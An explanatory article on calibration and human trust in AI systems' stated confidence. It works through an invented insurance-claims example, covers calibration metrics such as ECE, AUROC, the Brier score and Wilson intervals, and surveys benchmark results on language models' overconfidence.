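# How human supervisors come to trust an AI system's stated confidence over time

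## What stated confidence is, and what it means to trust it

Stated confidence is a probability, band or phrase that an AI system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely it is to be right. The supervisor, who oversees the system, can use it to decide which answers to accept, check or overrule, and is responsible for the result either way. For example, an AI system reads an insurance claim for a damaged roof, recommends denial because the policy excludes gradual wear, and displays "95% confident" beside the recommendation. The adjuster, who decides claims for the insurer, has a few minutes to make a decision. A wrongful denial would leave the policyholder paying for a roof the insurer should have covered, while a wrongful payment would cost the insurer money. How much weight the adjuster should give the 95% depends on what produced the number and how often answers with that rating have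 been right.

### Numbers, bands and phrases

Confidence stated as a number can still be coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the language model Qwen3-32B write a confidence beside each of its answers on a standard text-classification dataset. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers carried exactly 95%. If the adjuster's system behaves like that, most claims get 95%, so the number hardly distinguishes the roof claim from the others. Coarse numbers also limit which cut-offs a supervisor can choose. On that dataset, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, a supervisor would have had to set aside 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between.

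A band such as "high", "medium" or "low" is visibly imprecise. If "high" covers everything from 80% upward, an adjuster who wants to accept only answers above 90% cannot tell which "high" answers qualify.

In ordinary conversation, AI systems most often state their confidence in phrases, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), and readers differ over what these phrases mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pooled earlier surveys and found that people took "very likely" to mean about 85% on average, but answers varied widely. In one of those surveys, from 1982, the middle range for "likely" was 55% to 85%, so one adjuster may read the word as slightly better than even odds and another as close to certain. Readers also differ over "very confident", according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026).

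Whether a model states its confidence in words or numbers can also affect how much certainty it expresses. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in situations that called for uncertainty 14% of the time when using words and 80% of the time when using a numerical scale. This result comes from only one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a percentage is a more careful statement of confidence than a phrase.

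### Where the confidence comes from

The same "95%" can come from quite different measurements. One is the probability that the model gives to its own words. A language model builds text out of tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and computes a probability for each candidate token at each step. To score an answer of *n* tokens, developers often take the geometric mean of their probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long:

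score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. This score measures how expected the wording was, given the text before it. A high score often accompanies a correct answer, but the score does not measure correctness, and it shifts when the preceding text changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The same answers scored an average of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Many commercial services do not release token probabilities, which leaves their customers with cruder methods.

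One of these is repetition, in which a developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how many of the answers agree. With four runs the score can only be a multiple of 25%, so four runs could not have produced the adjuster's 95%. A more serious weakness is that all the runs share one model's misconceptions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried three extra runs on 99 trivia questions. Four of the nine wrong answers from DeepSeek Flash, and two of the eight from Claude Sonnet 5, came back unchanged in every extra run. These are too few errors to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every run.

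The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to write a number next to its answer, which works through any text interface. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produces this number. They found that the model forms an internal representation of confidence just after the answer and retrieves it when it writes the number. When they transplanted that representation from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the written confidence dropped, although the question and answer had not changed. The representation also contained information that token probabilities did not.

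So a written number can rest on a real evaluation of the answer, but it can also fail to reflect that evaluation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters, small by current standards, wrote near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they were right or wrong, even though their internal states partly separated right answers from wrong ones. The number also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same fixed answers, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. An adjuster told to check everything below 80% would have checked a different set of claims if a developer had rephrased the prompt.

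Developers can combine methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted the digits of the written number by their token probabilities, which turned a handful of values into at least 630 on each of four datasets. In the example above, a supervisor could then exceed 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. But this again requires the token probabilities, and an adjuster seldom knows which method produced the figure on the screen.

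### Trust in the system, trust in the signal, and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of trust in machines, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It treats reliance as a behaviour, in which the supervisor either accepts the system's answer or does not.

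Once a system displays its confidence, the attitude has two parts. *Trust in the system* is a supervisor's general expectation that the system is right. *Trust in the signal* is the belief that higher stated confidence means a more probably correct answer. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, give each part its own term in an equation. If *c* is the confidence on the screen and *v* is the supervisor's own estimate that the answer is right, then

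log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers *v* at every level of confidence. The slope *w* is sensitivity to the signal. A supervisor with *w* at zero gives every answer the same chance of being right, and one with a negative *w* thinks an answer is less likely to be right when the displayed confidence is higher. Li and Steyvers estimated that their 200 participants, who judged an AI's answers in a simple visual task, began on average with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69. A supervisor with those values treats a displayed 50% as about 65%, and a displayed 95% as about 93%. On average, then, participants had some trust in both the AI's answers and its stated confidence before they had evidence that either was reliable.

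Two adjusters show why the difference matters. Ana accepts every recommendation, while Ben accepts only those marked high confidence and rejects the rest. Suppose each handles 100 claims, half of them marked high confidence, from three imaginary systems.

| System | Ana accepts everything | Ben accepts only high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98 answers right: 49 of 50 at high confidence, 49 of 50 at low | Accepts 2 wrong answers | Accepts 1 wrong answer, rejects 49 right ones |
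| 70 answers right: 48 of 50 at high confidence, 22 of 50 at low | Accepts 30 wrong answers | Accepts 2 wrong answers, rejects 22 right ones |
| 70 answers right: 35 of 50 at high confidence, 35 of 50 at low | Accepts 30 wrong answers | Accepts 15 wrong answers, rejects 35 right ones |

With the 98% system, Ana has the better policy unless even two mistakes are too many. Ben rejects 49 good answers to avoid one bad one, because the confidence he relies on carries no information. The system in the middle row is much less accurate, but its confidence is very informative, so Ben's policy is right and Ana's is careless. In the last row, neither policy is good. Ben accepts half as many wrong answers as Ana only because he accepts half as many answers, and 30% of the answers each of them accepts are wrong. Ben's policy does not protect him when the stated confidence is uninformative, even though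 he looks more prudent than Ana in every row.

The adjusters' behaviour is a poor guide to their beliefs. Ana may accept everything because she thinks the system is excellent, or because she has four minutes per claim. The psychologist Linda Skitka found a wide gap between belief and behaviour in experiments for NASA. In the work reported in *Automation*, she gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was right 94% of the time. The students put its accuracy at about 82%. Yet when the aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew the other instruments were always accurate. Asking the students how much they trusted the aid would not have predicted well how they used it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also found their human instructors more credible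 than AI but turned to AI more, because approaching a person had social drawbacks.

### When reliance goes wrong

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, points out that counting how often people agree with a system detects neither problem. Someone who goes along with a very accurate system will score well without telling right answers from wrong ones.

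Both definitions depend on hindsight. Suppose an AI's confidence is well calibrated at 95%, meaning that answers given with that confidence are right 95 times in 100. A supervisor who accepts all of them will accept five wrong answers in every hundred, and each of the five counts as over-reliance, even though none of them shows that the supervisor's trust was misplaced. Only a pattern over many cases can show that, which is part of why it is hard to judge trust in a confidence signal from any one claim.

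Two well-studied tendencies distort how much people rely on an automated aid. One is automation bias, the tendency to let the aid replace one's own attention and checking. Skitka divides the resulting errors into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid against other available evidence. An adjuster commits an omission error by overlooking a forged invoice that the system passed, and a commission error by signing the roof denial despite an engineer's report of storm damage in the file. In the flight task, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events against 84 for those without it, and the aid did harm almost only in the cases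 that it got wrong.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better statistical one. In the main task, participants predicted how well business students had done, then chose whether their own forecasts or a model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human make larger errors did not put people off the human as much.

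These findings are compatible. Skitka's students were busy with another task when an aid prompted them, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to make a deliberate choice after seeing a run of errors. An adjuster could easily show both tendencies in one week, approving the system's denials without checking them and then ignoring the system after an embarrassing reversal.

### Matching trust to what the system can do

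Research on this problem predates language models. In the early 1990s Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurization plant, who could leave the controls on automatic or take over by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a University of Illinois study, covers four such experiments, which measured operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own skill. Faults lowered trust, which did not fully recover when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this is partly because an operator who has switched to manual control no longer sees how the automatic controller performs.

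In their 2004 review, Lee and See used such results to argue that trust in automation should match its capability. Too much trust can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators showed the opposite problem, disuse, when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also judge trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well large differences in capability are reflected in large differences in trust, and specificity is whether trust follows particular functions and moments or only the system as a whole. Trust in a confidence signal should be highly specific, since it is supposed to change from one claim to the next.

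Supervisors can learn from experience how far to trust a system's stated confidence, but they don't always. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, describe the process as a cycle. A user sees an answer and its confidence, accepts or rejects the answer according to a mental model of the system, finds out whether it was right, and revises the model. Lee and See observe that people seldom use automation they distrust, so they learn little that might change their minds. People who trust it highly may check it less, so they can go on trusting it despite occasional faults. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency among experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not remove it. An adjuster may therefore see thousands of 95% recommendations and still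 misjudge how reliable they are. The question is when experience brings a supervisor's trust into line with the value of the signal, and what the supervisor has to see for that to happen.

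## How calibration is tested against known outcomes

A calibration test compares a system's stated confidence with how often its answers turn out to be right. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a system is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | stated confidence = c) = c, for every value of c

so that about 80 of every 100 answers given at 80% are right. Much of the method comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier published one of the standard scores in 1950.

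An insurer usually has to test a model's calibration itself. For *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) read the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures. Even a published figure would describe calibration on the developer's test questions, and an insurer needs to know how well calibrated the model is on the claims it handles.

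### Collecting the answers and the ground truth

A claims desk might test its AI system on 1,000 past claims, recording for each one whether the system recommends paying or denying and how confident it says it is. The desk should keep the claims on which the system gives no usable answer. Without them, the remaining claims would probably be easier, and the system would look better than it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem on four-option questions by scoring every refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence.

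The desk then needs to know the correct decision for each claim, meaning the one that the policy and the facts supported. It could ask senior adjusters to decide each claim again without seeing the recommendation, since a reviewer who saw it might go along with it. The invented desk has an outcome for all 1,000 claims, but real desks often lack a complete set.

Mistakes in the ground truth can look like miscalibration. Suppose the system is right on 95% of the claims it marks 95%, and the reviewers, independently, get 5% of the same claims wrong. On a pay-or-deny decision, the system and the reviewers would then agree only 90.5% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated system would appear overconfident by 4.5 percentage points. It therefore helps to check the reviewers too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg,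 2026) reports that a person re-graded 200 answers that software had graded and agreed with the software on 195. In all five disagreements, the software had marked a correct mathematical answer wrong because of its formatting, so the errors all lowered measured accuracy instead of cancelling out.

### Bins and the reliability diagram

The next step is to sort the answers by confidence and calculate the accuracy at each level. The desk's system uses only three levels, fewer than most real systems, though those also tend to repeat a few values.

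| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | +5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 246 | 82% | −2 points |
| 60% | 100 | 64 | 64% | −4 points |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | +2 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. Where a point falls below that line, the system was right less often than it stated, so it was overconfident at that level. Where a point falls above the line, it was underconfident. Here the 95% point lies below the diagonal and the other two lie slightly above it. An adjuster who trusts the 95% figure expects 30 wrong answers among those 600 claims, but there are 60.

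A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues point out, so forecasters often print a bar chart of the counts underneath.

When a system states many different confidence values, few claims share any one of them, so the tester groups neighbouring values into bins, such as 90% to 100%, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The choice of bins can change the plot a great deal. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots the same season of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams differ drastically.

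They propose letting the data choose the bins. Their procedure starts with a separate bin for each stated confidence value, then merges neighbouring bins wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, repeating until no such falls remain. On the desk's data it would merge nothing, because accuracy already rises from 64% to 82% to 90%. The drawback is that merging would hide a genuine reversal, such as a system that is less accurate when it states 100% confidence than when it states 90%.

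### Expected calibration error and signed overconfidence

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For *N* answers sorted into bins, where bin *k* holds nₖ answers with accuracy aₖ and average confidence cₖ,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

For the desk, the weighted average gap is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.040, or four percentage points.

Because ECE takes the absolute size of each gap, it does not show whether a system is too confident or not confident enough. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report a signed measure beside it:

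overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

The desk's average confidence is 87% and its accuracy is 85%, so its overconfidence is +0.02. A weakness of this figure is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Here, underconfidence at 60% and 80% offsets part of the overconfidence at 95%, where most of the claims are.

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin, so ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. If the desk put its 80% and 95% answers into one bin, its ECE would fall from 0.040 to 0.028. With all its answers in a single bin, it would fall to 0.020, even though no answer or confidence had changed. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports a similar difference in real data. GPT-5.2's answers to one set of exam questions had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. An ECE quoted without its binning method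 is therefore hard to compare with any other.

Using too many bins makes a calibration test less reliable, because each bin holds so few answers that its measured accuracy is mostly noise. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) calculated the maximum number of bins for a related problem, testing models that forecast a whole range of possible values. In one of his examples, 5,000 test cases could support up to 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the number of cases, so 1,000 cases could support only 12.

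A more basic problem is that a low ECE does not make confidence useful. Suppose another vendor's system makes the same 1,000 recommendations and gives each one 85% confidence. Since 850 are right, its only bin has no gap and its ECE is 0, so by this measure it is better calibrated than the desk's own system.

But the constant 85% can't help an adjuster choose which claims to check. An adjuster with time to check 100 claims can pick the 100 that the desk's system marks 60%, and will find 36 wrong answers. With the constant system, the adjuster can only pick at random, and would find about 15. As *JUCAL* (2026) notes, a classifier can reach an ECE of zero while ignoring its input.

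Developers can also lower ECE without making a model's confidence scores more informative. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) examined methods that reduced a model's confidence on all questions alike. ECE fell because average confidence moved closer to average accuracy, but the scores became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### AUROC

AUROC measures that separation directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

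AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one. A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The desk has 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones, which make 127,500 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57,456 pairs, and the two are tied in 47,988. Counting each tie as half gives 81,450 out of 127,500, an AUROC of 0.64. The system's confidence helps only modestly in telling right answers from wrong ones, partly because its three confidence levels leave so many ties. The constant system has an AUROC of 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

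AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If a software fault divided all of them by ten, so that the desk's 95% became 9.5%, the AUROC would still be 0.64. This matters whenever someone acts on a fixed cut-off. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two models of cardiovascular risk that other researchers had compared on two million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost the same (0.771 and 0.776), but the second model overestimated risk. Treating everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 with the second model, against 110 with the first. An insurer that sends every claim with a confidence below 80% to a person could similarly misjudge the number of reviews.

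### The Brier score

The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

An answer given at 95% confidence adds a penalty of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The desk's average penalty is 0.123, slightly better than the constant system's 0.1275.

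Squaring the difference has a useful consequence. Suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the system states a confidence of *c*. The expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on *c*, and the one before it is zero only when *c* equals *q*. The system therefore gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If the system reports 95% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct, its expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.3625.

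Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, not its square, a system that was 60% sure of an answer would do best to report 100%, for an expected penalty of 0.40 instead of the 0.48 it would get by reporting 60%. A developer who trained a system on that score would teach it to exaggerate. ECE is not proper either, as the constant system's perfect result shows.

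When every answer in a bin has the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

where *a* is overall accuracy. The first part is miscalibration, as in ECE but with squared gaps. The second, resolution, is how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the average, and it lowers the score. The remainder is the score of a system that always reports its average accuracy. For the desk, the parts are 0.0018 − 0.0062 + 0.1275 = 0.1231. Its system beats the constant one because it gains more from resolution than it loses through miscalibration.

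| System, with the same 1,000 recommendations | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The desk's system (95%, 80%, 60%) | +0.02 | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.64 |
| The same, relabelled 90%, 82% and 64% | 0 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.64 |
| Always 85% | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.50 |
| The desk's confidences divided by ten | −0.76 | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.64 |

Relabelling fixes the calibration but cannot improve the ranking. The desk would also need to check the new labels on fresh claims, because labels fitted to these 1,000 claims are bound to match them.

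A single Brier score does not show whether a system's problem is calibration or discrimination, and it depends heavily on how easy the claims are. A system that is right 98% of the time and always states 98% confidence scores 0.0196, far better than the desk's system, but its stated confidence doesn't help supervisors find the errors. Scores are safe to compare only when they are based on the same claims. Even then, a useful difference can look tiny, such as the 0.0044 between the desk's system and the constant one.

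Ghosh and colleagues found a real case in which the less informative signal had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). They tested small open models on 842 questions and compared the models' verbal ratings of their own confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The verbal ratings had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement, largely because they stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, and would have been more useful to a supervisor trying to find wrong answers.

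### How many claims the test needs

The desk's 95% answers were right 90% of the time, but 600 claims are only a sample. A confidence interval gives a range of true accuracies that are compatible with the result. For right-or-wrong outcomes, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson after comparing several methods. For an observed accuracy *a* on *n* claims it runs between

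( a + z²/2n ± z × √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 540 right out of 600, this gives 87.3% to 92.2%. The stated 95% lies well outside, so the desk can conclude that the system is overconfident at that level, provided the ground truth is sound.

If the desk had tested only 40 such claims and found 36 right, the observed accuracy would be the same 90%, but the interval would run from 76.9% to 96.0% and include 95%. A system that was right 95% of the time would get 36 or fewer right in about one such test in seven. Getting 72 right out of 80 would be just enough to rule out 95%. But a system with a true accuracy of 90% would get 72 or fewer right in only slightly more than half of such tests, so a desk that planned for 80 claims would often fail to detect that the system's accuracy was below 95%.

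The desk's other two gaps could be due to chance. The interval runs from 77.3% to 85.9% for a stated confidence of 80%, and from 54.2% to 72.7% for a stated confidence of 60%, so both intervals include the stated figure.

The more familiar textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when every answer is right, because it then leaves no uncertainty about the system's accuracy. For 40 correct answers out of 40, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval is 91.2% to 100%.

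Small samples also distort ECE. Chance always leaves some gap between confidence and accuracy, and because ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, they don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated system with the desk's mix of confidences would score about 0.014 on average in a test of 1,000 claims, and about 0.042 in a test of 100. The desk's ECE of 0.040 is evidence of miscalibration only because the sample was large. Opposite errors within a bin can also cancel and lower the estimate, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE could be too high or too low in finite samples.

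Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a full calibration curve. The desk has plenty of right answers but only 150 wrong ones, and at its error rate it would need about 1,330 claims to reach 200. The minimum is a rough guide, since *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* shows that the number needed depends on how common the outcome is and how well the model discriminates.

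With less data, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to estimate just two numbers, an intercept and a slope:

log(a / (1 − a)) = intercept + slope × log(c / (1 − c))

Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, while a slope below 1 means the stated confidences are too extreme. The desk's data give an intercept of about 0.55 and a slope of about 0.58. The equation has the same form as the one Li and Steyvers used for a supervisor's trust, so these are also the baseline trust and sensitivity that would suit this system. Their average participant began close to these values, but would still trust this system slightly too much when it states 95% confidence.

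All these intervals assume that the claims are independent. Two hundred roof claims from one hailstorm are not, because they may share a policy wording, a contractor and a type of damage, and a system that misreads the wording will get many of them wrong. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which language models played games. Many trials shared a prompt and a history, and intervals that allowed for this were typically 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals. If the desk's claims were as closely related, its interval at 95% would extend roughly ten points either side of 90%, and the test would no longer show that the system was overconfident.

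### Calibration within claim types and groups

A system that is well calibrated on average can still be badly calibrated for particular kinds of claim. Of the desk's 300 answers at 80%, 82% were right, which is close to the stated figure. But suppose half were water-damage claims, with 141 of 150 right (94%), and half were theft claims, with 105 of 150 right (70%). Each group is large enough for its interval to exclude 80%, but the reliability diagram for the whole desk would not show that the system was underconfident on water damage and overconfident on theft.

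Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. The models tended to be overconfident on some sets of questions, such as logic problems from law-school admission tests, and underconfident on others, such as science trivia.

For an insurer, one of the most important divisions is between recommendations to pay and recommendations to deny. Suppose that 500 of the desk's 600 answers marked 95% recommend payment and 465 of those are right, while the other 100 recommend denial and 75 of those are right. The total is still 540 right answers, but a denial marked 95%, like the one for the damaged roof, would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

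The same reasoning applies to groups of people. If theft claims come mostly from a few neighbourhoods, residents there get less reliable recommendations at the same displayed confidence. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* checks for such differences in a hospital system by measuring calibration separately by race, gender, facility, type of hospital and type of payor. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, because a tester who examines 20 perfectly calibrated groups with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each should expect one to look miscalibrated.

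No test can cover every possible group. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, from agreement on average up to agreement for every combination of case characteristics, and they call the last level utopian. Dividing the desk's 1,000 claims by ten claim types and three levels of confidence would produce 30 groups of about 33 claims each, and the 36 out of 40 above shows how little the desk could conclude from a group that small. The desk has to decide in advance which divisions matter most, and collect extra claims for those.

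### When to test again

A calibration result applies only to the system and mix of cases tested. If thefts rise until they make up four-fifths of the desk's 80% answers, accuracy at that level will fall from 82% to about 75%, even though the system hasn't changed. The same problem arises when medical models move between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that was built on 5,677 patients from 18 centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its estimates there were too high overall and too extreme until researchers refitted it to the local data.

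A supervisor also cannot count on stated confidence to fall as much as accuracy when the cases get harder. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained specifically to improve its calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A test on the easier problems would have misled a supervisor about how far to trust the model on the harder ones.

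A new version of the model also needs a new test, even if the old method of producing confidence still seems to work. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, followed open models through successive stages of training and picked out the questions that a model answered correctly at one stage but not at another. For one model, confidence based on repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.886 on a full set of quiz questions, almost equal to the 0.890 of a method trained on the later versions. On the questions where the versions differed, the scores were 0.760 and 0.825. The gap was much smaller on the full set because most questions had the same result in both versions. An insurer that updates its system should therefore look separately at the claims where the old and new versions give different results.

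## How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

Most language models state more confidence than their accuracy supports, and the gap grows as questions get harder. The best recent models are close to calibrated on some tasks, but their discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, has improved less consistently. This is a problem for a supervisor who has to choose which answers to check.

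### Two broad tests

ConfidenceBench, a benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 new four-option questions, kept private so that models could not learn them in training. The questions fall into four equal groups: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a well-known text, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving a probability with each answer.

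Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which would average 0.1875.

That baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because a guesser who is right a quarter of the time can safely state low confidence in everything, while the results of a model that is right about half the time are more uncertain. A fairer comparison is *a*(1 − *a*), the score each model would have earned by always stating its own average accuracy *a*.

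| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
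| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, only Flash-Lite was far worse than a model with uninformative confidence. The other four models that missed the 0.1875 baseline were close to that level or slightly better. Of the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much from varying its confidence.

The human baseline was one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer had the lowest ECE, 0.053, but one person is not enough to show how people in general compare with models. The three runs also used the same 200 questions, so the small differences near the top might not recur on a new set.

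Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on a wider range of material, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which helped cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. If the missing questions were harder than the rest, the true gap between confidence and accuracy was probably wider.

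### The hard-easy effect

Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which the average gap of nine points hides. Psychologists documented the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to study difficulty separately from subject matter. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is much easier than guessing within one, but the question is otherwise the same. The researchers used US government life tables to calculate the actual probability that each guess falls within the margin, so they could compare the model's stated probability with the actual one instead of waiting for a single outcome.

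When the margin widened from one year to 20 years, the models' average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%. This increase was too small, since the actual probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

The results differed sharply between "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval | Average confidence | Average actual probability | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
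|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.732 |

The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. At a slope of 0, confidence falls as fast as the chance of success as tasks get harder, and at 1 it hardly falls at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, had a slope of 0.996. The chat and reasoning models guessed almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference between the two groups was in their confidence. But reasoning may not fully explain that difference, because the chat group included several older and smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, close to the reasoning group's average.

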